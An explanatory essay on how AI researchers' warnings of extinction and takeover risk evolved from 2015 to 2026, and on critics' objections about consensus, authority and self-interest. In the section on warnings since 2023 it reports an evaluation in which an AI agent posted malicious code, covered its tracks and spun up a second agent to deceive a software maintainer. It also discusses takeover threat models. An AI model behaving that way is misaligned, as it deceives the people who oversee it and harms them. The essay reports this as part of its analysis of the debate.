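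Hinton changed his mind partly because a chatbot correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny. Fortune (2024) traces his alarm to that moment. Rodney Brooks's warning about mistaking performance for competence applies to some extent, since a program that explains one joke might fail with the next. But Hinton had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to explain jokes for a long time. His own prediction had failed, which is a good reason to revise the beliefs behind it.

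Hinton also reconsidered his long-held belief that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He noticed that large language models, the type of network behind ChatGPT, had far fewer connections than a brain but, by his estimate, contained about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He thought this might be because digital networks have a better way of learning.

Many identical copies of a network can run on different computers, learn from different data and send each other the changes to their connection strengths. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said. People have to explain things to each other, which is slow. Bengio, who found Hinton's argument convincing, gave the rate of spoken language as 39 bits per second. At that rate, dictating a billion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13 years of non-stop talking, while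 an ordinary gigabit network link could transfer them in 16 seconds.

If Hinton was right, human-level AI would not stay at human level for long, because it would have the advantages of digital hardware from the start. He had once expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, but now thought five to 20 years was more likely.

Hinton argued that a very intelligent machine would be dangerous because, if it could set its own subgoals, it would soon find that getting more control "helps you achieve other goals". This argument is separate from the joke and the argument about hardware, neither of which is evidence of that danger. He said he had no simple solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that this was unlikely because companies and countries compete.

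### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio, who had suggested renaming the field "artificial stupidity", first looked for ChatGPT's failures after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and he found some. But in his August 2023 essay, he wrote that within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually worked. He decided that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected.

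Bengio's research since the mid-2010s had been about what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some of the ingredients for it. Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was noticeably better at reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power and longer training or better data. If so, companies could get further improvements by spending more money, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. He had also spent over two years on a new training method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He therefore changed his estimate for human-level AI from decades to centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence in the new range.

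Bengio's experience of building AI was clearly useful here. Anyone could see that ChatGPT was impressive, but it took a specialist to judge that the design had probably hardly changed and to know that people were already working on what was missing.

His view of the danger changed more slowly. Time reported that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust, intellectually and emotionally. He signed the March letter calling for a pause, and a post of 5 April that Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes includes the admission "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". His early worries were largely about misuse, since someone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for a harmful purpose. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By the end of May he had described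 four ways in which an AI might come to have goals that conflict with people's interests, which DW summarised:

- A malicious person could give it a harmful goal.
- Its designers could specify a goal badly.
- It could adopt harmful subgoals in pursuit of a harmless goal.
- Something like evolution could favour the more selfish systems.

In June, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

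The two men were moved mostly by evidence about how soon AI would match people. Bengio already knew Russell's argument about losing control, but it became urgent to him once he no longer thought human-level AI was far away. This suggests that he had been calm mainly because he expected a long wait. Someone who still thinks human-level AI is a century away therefore gets little reason to worry now from either man's experience, except that two experts who used to expect a long wait no longer do.

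Hinton and Bengio did not reach their conclusions entirely independently. Both reacted to the same generation of language models, both settled on a range of 5 to 20 years, and Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May, so two leading researchers changing their minds is stronger evidence than one, but not twice as strong.

### Insiders with an outsider's argument

After the May 2023 statement, nobody could truthfully say that only people who did not build AI were warning about extinction. The signers included Sutskever and colleagues at OpenAI, who were practitioners by even the strictest definition because they had shipped one of the best-known AI products in the world.

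Most of the famous warnings in 2014 came from outsiders, and Hinton's signature in 2023 does not change that. The practitioners who had given early warnings, Russell, Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro, all signed the 2023 statement.

Press coverage changed as well. In 2015, ITPro's headline on an open letter signed by thousands of people named Stephen Hawking. In 2023, Roose's headline attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders" and DW's to "Top AI executives". Readers who had learned about the risk from a physicist were now hearing about it from the people selling the technology. This made it much harder to repeat the claim that the warnings came from outsiders, and it gave sceptics a new reason to be suspicious.

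The argument had changed very little. Hinton's remark about control and subgoals is the instrumental convergence thesis. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told an audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things", which is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Researchers who could assess these claims directly had no need to wait for Hinton. Anyone who ignored the claims when a philosopher made them but took them seriously when Hinton did was responding to his reputation.

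### Sofge's witnesses, eight years later

Sofge chose the people he cited in January 2015 before anyone knew how they would respond to events in 2023, so they are a fairer test than a group picked afterwards.

Of the three researchers, only Bengio signed the 2023 statement. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed when it came out and is not on the later list. Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the Vicarious co-founder whom Sofge also questioned, are not on that list either.

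LeCun had publicly disagreed with such warnings for years, so his absence is easy to interpret, but George's is less clear. By 2023 George was working at DeepMind, where Hassabis, Legg and dozens of their colleagues signed, so he may well have seen the statement and decided not to sign. He may also have missed it, or he may dislike signing public statements. A missing name is much weaker evidence of someone's opinion than a signature.

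The result is similar for the wider group of seven unworried practitioners in the 2015 articles. Bengio is the only one on the list of signatories, so he is not typical of the group. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman are missing, along with LeCun, George and Phoenix.

The comparison also shows that the 2023 statement was much harder to sign than the open letter of January 2015. LeCun, George, Phoenix and Etzioni all signed that milder letter, but none of them signed the sentence about extinction. Signing a document is stronger evidence of a person's views when some well-informed people decline to sign it, so the 2023 list is better evidence of real concern than the 2015 list, even though it has far fewer names.

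Sofge's advice to "listen to these researchers" was usable while they all said roughly the same thing. Readers could no longer follow it in 2023, when Bengio thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and LeCun disagreed.

### A list is not a survey

The consensus premise can mean that no one who really knows AI is worried or, more weakly, that most of them are not. The 2023 statement refuted the stronger version because its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world according to the centre's press release.

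The weaker form of the argument is about proportions, and the list of signers isn't enough to test it because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and decided not to sign. If 400 AI scientists received it and 310 signed, the field was alarmed, but if 10,000 received it, most were not interested. Grace and her colleagues contacted about 18,500 researchers for their survey later in 2023, and 310 is less than 2% of that number.

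The list probably omits most researchers who had some concern. At least 1,500 people in Grace's survey gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, about five times the number of AI scientists who signed. Some of them would have refused to sign even if asked, perhaps because they thought a 5% chance did not deserve comparison with nuclear war. The statement also gives no probability, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside one who put it at 50%.

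Other practitioners quickly disagreed with the signers. A week later, Ng responded in a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, though he acknowledged that the signers included AI scientists "who I really respect". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a sceptical essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, came from researchers with equally good credentials. Blake Richards holds a research chair at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, where many of the signers worked. That August, Bengio wrote of "pronounced disagreements among top AI researchers" and wondered how generally rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly.

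The surveys remain the best evidence of what most practitioners thought, but the statement's signatories were named. A reader who did not trust the median of anonymous survey answers could look up Barto or Goodfellow and find out what they had built.

### Deferring to practitioners after 2023

The premise that practitioners are the best judges of AI risk caused the most trouble for people who had relied on it. They had used it to discount Musk's warnings, but it also implied that a warning from Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Sutskever deserved a lot of weight. Someone who had used the premise in 2015 had to either accept this or give up the premise and argue about the risk directly.

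People could still disagree about which practitioners to believe. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. By the summer of 2023, Hinton and Bengio were alarmed about AI risk and LeCun was not. A simple calculation shows roughly what someone who trusted all three equally should have concluded.

As before, the numbers are invented. Someone starts with a 10% chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. They think an expert would be alarmed with probability 0.5 if the risk were serious and 0.1 if it were not, so each alarmed expert multiplies the odds by 5. An expert would be calm with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so each calm expert multiplies the odds by 5/9. If the three judged the matter independently, the odds become

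1/9 × 5 × 5 × 5/9 ≈ 1.54,

which is a probability of about 61%. If Bengio had merely followed Hinton, his alarm would add nothing, the odds would be about 0.31 and the probability about 24%. The truth about Hinton and Bengio is somewhere between full independence and none, so a person with these assumptions should end up somewhere between 24% and 61%.

The exact figures are arbitrary, but even the lower one is more than twice the starting point. When experts are split, their views don't cancel out if alarm is the more surprising response. Someone who thinks scientists are easily alarmed, or that fame encourages them to make dramatic statements, would choose different numbers and could get a result much closer to 10%.

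Hinton and Bengio also had less obvious reason to be biased towards alarm than most people who give warnings, since both were casting doubt on their own life's work. The motives of the AI company heads who signed are harder to judge, and critics soon suggested that they had signed for commercial reasons.

The 2023 statement gives no reasons, so it can persuade only readers who trust the signers' judgment on the question. The argument it helped to defeat had the same weakness. Practitioners still had no track record of judging superintelligent machines, so a reader who had rejected Sofge's appeal to Bengio's authority for that reason should be careful about relying on Bengio's signature. What Bengio learned from GPT-4 is safer to rely on because other people can examine that evidence.

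### Warnings since 2023

Practitioners have continued to give warnings, and their demands have grown. In mid-2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to be more open about risks, in a letter that Hinton and Bengio endorsed. That September, Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao were among experts urging governments to act. Their proposals included funds for independent research on technical safety checks. Yao, a Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, came to the subject from outside Silicon Valley. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the website of a series of international meetings of scientists, lists him as a signatory of joint statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

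On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Decoder counted more than 1,000 signers, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Prince Harry and Richard Branson also signed, but SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) named only the two computer scientists in its headline. The headline was also imprecise about the request, since the signers wanted to prohibit superintelligence, not all artificial general intelligence.

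The coalition behind this statement was broader than the one of 2023, but it probably had less support inside the AI companies. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the first signers. SiliconANGLE thought it notable that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Dozens of people from those companies had signed the 2023 statement. AI researchers risk very little by calling the prevention of extinction a priority, but they could lose their jobs for supporting a ban on what their employer is trying to build. The drop in signatures may therefore be due more to the call for a ban than to how worried they were.

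The most alarming forecast from a practitioner came a year later, when Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Hinton hosted the lectures, and Legg was on the committee that nominates the lecturers. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, Christiano was an early researcher at OpenAI, where he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and led a team that scaled it up for real products. He later became technical director of the US government's AI Safety Institute.

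Christiano began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who wanted to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. His definition does not require any deaths, however, so he was talking about existential risk, not only extinction. He put the chance of a takeover in those three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies continued to develop AI as fast as possible.

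In a podcast published a few days later, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put it significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

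Like Hinton and Bengio in 2023, he cited evidence about capabilities, pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also had evidence about behaviour, which hardly existed in 2023. According to Field's report from Toronto, he described a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the person who maintained the software got in its way, the agent covered its tracks and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the change was reasonable. The incident shows an AI system deceiving a person who stood between it and its goal, which Bostrom could only describe as a possibility in 2014, though it does not show that a takeover is likely within three years.

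Christiano is undoubtedly a practitioner, but he has written about the problem for more than a decade and was worried about it long before ChatGPT. His continued worry is less surprising than Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind, so it is weaker evidence for an outsider. He did change his view of how soon the problem might arise and what people should do about it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that "we should probably slow down immediately", by which he meant not training bigger and smarter models until there were better safeguards.

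He also wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months at least. He admitted that few people shared this view. He said a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

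## How critics of extinction warnings argued after 2023

In 2015 Erik Sofge told readers of Popular Science to believe AI researchers over Bill Gates. In 2023 Gates and hundreds of AI researchers signed the same one-sentence statement about extinction, so critics needed a different argument against the people giving the warning. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

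### The self-interest objection

Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extremely powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Sam Altman's position.

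According to HeraldNet's opinion column *Comment*, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg talked openly about the existential threat from AI when they first sought money for DeepMind from investors such as Peter Thiel, and they got the money. Such talk did not put these investors off, though they may have invested for other reasons. Legg had also written about the danger in his 2008 thesis, before he had a company to raise money for.

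Ryan Calo, the law professor, objected on 30 May 2023, the day the statement came out, and set out his reasons in an essay for Undark. He asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He thought one reason companies warn of extinction was that talking about a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with the harm AI already does through biased decisions, invented facts, surveillance and lost jobs. He thought action against extinction would probably amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. The other reason was that "doomsaying is great marketing", because businesses and governments that believe AI is so powerful will be afraid of falling behind.

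In his 2017 essay, Calo reported the view that warnings came almost exclusively from outsiders because people in the field could see no path to such a machine. In 2023 he still saw no obvious path, but hundreds of people in the field were giving the warning. If the absence of practitioners had suggested that the case was weak, their arrival should have counted at least slightly in its favour. Calo avoided this conclusion by attributing their concern partly to their interests.

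He knew many of the signers and did not accuse them of lying. He thought most of them were "genuinely concerned". His argument that depends least on their motives is that money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to preventing extinction does not go to reducing present harms. According to Popular Science, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement, thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

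Andrew Ng suggested another motive in October 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI (models anyone can download and modify), "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought this fear would lead governments to require licences for AI, which would crush innovation.

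Yann LeCun also accused the heads of leading AI companies of lobbying for rules that would favour them. But in a post that VentureBeat reproduced, he wrote that he had not used the word "lying", and that some of these leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they were wrong, and that they had a superiority complex that made them trust only themselves with AI. His version of the objection is more plausible than Ng's because it doesn't require a conspiracy, only that people can sincerely believe things that suit them.

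### Signers with little to sell

On the day of the statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. VentureBeat later reported in an editor's note that, according to the centre, over 90% of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, are prominent in effective altruism. So most of the money came from people worried about AI. That is a reason for some caution, but it does not fit the theory that AI companies were paying for the campaign.

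Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* compares the theory that warnings are marketing with what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by late 2024. If fear sold AI, these executives should have been spreading it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. His company had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, mostly by selling chips for AI. Elon Musk was the only current head of one of the largest technology companies to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk.

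Altman also became more optimistic about AI as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before he had an AI company to promote, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

A sceptic could reply that frightening talk helps a young company attract attention and funding, and that the company drops it once it has customers to reassure. That may be true of Altman, but it would explain only the warnings of a few founders while their companies were young. Most of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement had not founded an AI company.

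Geoffrey Hinton gave his own case as a counterexample. Replying to Ng, he wrote that "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory" was that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire, so leaving may not have been much of a sacrifice. But the self-interest objection applies to him only if he gained something, and it is hard to see what he gained apart from attention, which he already had plenty of.

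Other signers had smaller interests. Scott Niekum, an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a laboratory for safe machine learning and robotics. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he was worried about AI's near-term effects on minority populations as well as long-term catastrophe. Calo's remark about donations to computer science labs might apply to him, since a grant that is trivial to Google can matter a lot to a university laboratory. It does not apply to Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who is not an AI practitioner. McKibben had a reason not to sign, because AI could take attention away from climate change. He told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

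Some critics questioned only the executives' sincerity. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’*, a short blog post, accepts that the researchers and academics were earnest, but not the executives, who were rapidly releasing the technology they called a threat to civilisation. The distinction is reasonable, because if Altman would have signed whether or not the danger was real, his signature is not evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe.

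People who play the risk down have interests too. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* points out that Meta, LeCun's employer, could profit if its open-source models became a kind of operating system for AI. The writer still thought LeCun was sincere, since someone so respected could choose his employer. Ng had co-founded two companies that offer online courses, and in a Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he worried that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. There is no good reason to think he was protecting his enrolments, but critics of the signers often had no better evidence of motive than a similar overlap between a person's business interests and their views.

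### A quiet majority

Ng's first response to the statement, in June 2023, was friendlier. In *Existential Risk?*, he cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who thought a "large, quiet majority" of people in AI were building useful software and did not share the fears of the "loud AI Safety crowd". LeCun likewise described Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as exceptions in an academic community that mostly supported open AI research.

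Manning's argument again relies on the consensus premise, in its weaker form. Anonymous surveys reach researchers who don't sign open letters, and in the largest one, later in 2023, more than half of the respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance. Manning was probably right that most researchers were busy with other things, but his claim is less well supported if he meant that they saw no danger.

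LeCun's claim was also about support for open research, and a researcher can support open research and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe. Manning's view, as Ng summarised it, was that the quiet majority believed the risks "can be mitigated". Someone who believed that could have signed the 2023 statement, which called for mitigating them.

Ng compared the new fears with those of Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking a decade earlier, but acknowledged that the new ones had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and planned to talk to people who might explain the risk to him. By October he was blaming large companies for creating the fear. This did not contradict his earlier position, since the scientists he respected did not necessarily represent those companies, but it gave his readers much less reason to listen to the scientists.

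### Kyunghyun Cho and hero scientists

Kyunghyun Cho, an associate professor at New York University, objected to the attention paid to Bengio and Hinton. Cho had done early work on neural machine translation that helped lead to the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and Bengio had been his supervisor. He told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for both men, but that the attention paid to them was "a kind of heroism in science". Thousands of people had built machine learning together over decades, and he thought it was no accident that the letters always put the same two names at the top.

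Cho also explained why he would not defer to anyone on this question. Deciding how much a risk matters means judging how likely each possible future is and how good or bad it would be. He said both judgements are partly subjective, so equally good scientists can reasonably disagree. For the same reason, he rarely told people his own view of the risk, because "my authority is not well-calibrated".

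This argument is better than most of the others here because Cho did not apply it only to people he disagreed with. If eminence is poor evidence about the future of AI, then LeCun's calm deserves no more deference than Hinton's alarm, and Sofge should not have asked readers to rely on Bengio in 2015. Cho's objection counts against the authority premise, and anyone who accepts the objection has to look at the reasons people give.

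Cho was less consistent when he called people worried about extinction "a fringe group" within machine learning. He had rejected appeals to famous names, but here he appealed to how many researchers held a view. He gave no figures, and the surveys don't support the word "fringe". He also wondered why people were "signing their names so lightly", and at least one signer soon gave him some support on that point.

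### One signer's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, a well-known expert on computer security, signed the 2023 statement. On 1 June, two days after it came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought all three should be taken seriously without panic. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

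Schneier's case is good evidence for the objection that the one-sentence statement committed its signers to very little. He also quoted Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. Meyer added that the statement's lack of detail must have appealed to company heads, who could make their technology sound powerful without accepting any limits on it.

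No one knows how many signers had misgivings like Schneier's. Lazar and his colleagues were guessing, and their guess does not fit Hinton or Bengio, who both thought human-level AI might be only five years away. Their guess is also about timing, not how serious the danger is.

Even so, the one-sentence statement was enough to contradict the claim that people who understood AI were not worried, provided most of its signers had read it more carefully than Schneier did.

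### Retired researchers, executives and builders

Other critics narrowed the definition of a practitioner. In the spring of 2023, LeCun was still saying that people terrified of AGI were rarely the ones who built AI models. Critics could exclude many of the best-known exceptions by defining a builder strictly enough. Hinton had retired, and Altman was an executive who had never been an AI researcher. Bengio and Russell worked at universities, which could not afford to train the largest models.

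In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave a good reason for listening to builders. Anyone can imagine how a turbojet might fail, he argued, but making one reliable takes expertise. On this view, people who warn about AI are like someone in 1930 who lists the ways jet engines could kill passengers without knowing how engineers would prevent those deaths. Huang put it more crudely in a magazine profile that Obsolete quotes: "I know how it works, so there's nothing there."

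Engineers made turbojets reliable by building them, watching some fail and correcting the faults. If LeCun is right that safety comes from this kind of experience, it is reasonable to ask whether people would survive the early failures of a superintelligent machine.

The strict definition does not exclude all the signers either. Ilya Sutskever and dozens of his colleagues at the leading companies were building the most advanced systems in the world when they signed. Hinton had left Google only weeks before, so his knowledge of its research was still current. A rule that excluded him in 2023 for not building large language models would probably also have excluded two critics of the warnings, Ng, a Stanford professor and education entrepreneur, and Rodney Brooks, who made robots.

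### Whether both objections can hold

A critic can consistently object that some people who warn about AI, such as Bostrom, do not build it, and that others, such as Altman, build it and profit from it. But using both objections to dismiss warnings in general is a problem, because almost everyone who could give a warning is open to at least one of them.

| Person giving the warning | Objection available |
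|---|---|
| Physicist or philosopher | Does not build AI |
| Head of an AI company | Profits from AI and may no longer do research |
| Researcher at an AI company | Has a salary and perhaps shares that depend on its success |
| Researcher who has left the company | No longer works on its current systems |
| Professor of machine learning | Does not build the largest systems and may want grants |
| AI safety researcher | Chose the field because of the worry |

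No single critic made all of these objections, and each has some merit. Together, though, they rule out almost everyone, because only someone building the most advanced AI without being paid for it would meet them all. Hinton is the clearest example. While he worked for Google, he had an interest in its success and held back from criticising companies. Once he left, critics could object that he was a retired researcher.

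If the objections ruled out every possible warning, they would apply equally whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so they would not be evidence of either. Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in 2015 about people who distrusted worried researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant. The sensible alternative is to discount each warning according to how serious the objection is, without dismissing it entirely. Critics would also have to discount reassurances in the same way, including those from Huang, who sells chips, and LeCun, who worked for Meta.

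An employee who resigned in protest might still be persuasive, because they would have recent knowledge of the systems and would be giving up a salary to speak. One employee resigned in this way in September 2026.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

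Critics soon objected to both men. Many people treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. It would have been strange marketing, because Hubinger implied that Anthropic might soon build something immensely powerful but also told investors that the company did not know how to control it.

Coxon had left, so critics questioned his standing instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon's fears of extinction within five years were absurd but defended him against false claims. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reports that someone had called Coxon an entry-level employee, although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon had plainly been a practitioner, so this critic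 adapted the non-practitioner argument to target his seniority.

Marcus took a better approach by separating what Coxon could know, such as what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, from claims that were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. A reader can accept Coxon's testimony that many of his colleagues were frightened without accepting that they were right.

The original form of the argument persisted because some of the best-known warnings still came from outsiders. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* points out that Yudkowsky began his career trying to build AGI himself, though trying is not the same as building something that works. In one passage, The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says that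 his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm involved in the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and the leader of a cult accused of links to several murders. His readers' conduct has even less bearing on whether he is right about AI than his lack of a degree.

Safety campaigners were also recruiting people from outside the field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they had begun working with social media creators, after a decade in which wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mostly on persuading elite institutions. People who distrusted Hawking on AI will presumably distrust these creators too, but the creators' involvement doesn't change how many researchers agree with the warnings.

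In US policy, the self-interest objection had become stronger by 2026. Obsolete reported that in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted regulation. By July 2026, leading AI companies were lobbying for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports critics' fear of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting an industry's biggest companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, and start-ups did not. But a rule can favour large companies and also make AI safer, so legislators would have to examine the rule itself.

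Deferring to people who built AI would not have helped the legislators, because three heads of companies that built AI or its hardware disagreed about what the danger was. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes their proposals from that month. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Huang argued that open models would help American developers and defenders against cyberattacks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, which Huang's company sells.

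In April 2026, LeCun was still arguing from the technology. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI sucks" and that systems that can manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". This is close to Brooks's old warning about mistaking performance for competence. The argument is harder to accept than it was in 2015, but anyone can test it against what the systems do, regardless of who makes it.

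Other critics reversed the premise that building AI gives people more authority to judge its risks. The summary line of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) states that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". The same day, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that stories of apocalypse and redemption both distract from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Philip Ball, a science writer, had some grounds for distrusting the industry's predictions, because many have been wrong. But the mistakes went in both directions, and Brooks's reassurance about the next few hundred years relied on one of them.

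The summary of a second article, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Before there was an AI industry, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener warned about machines that people could not control. In 2015, when Musk and Hawking were the best-known people giving the warning, critics usually complained that outsiders were imposing it on the people who built AI.
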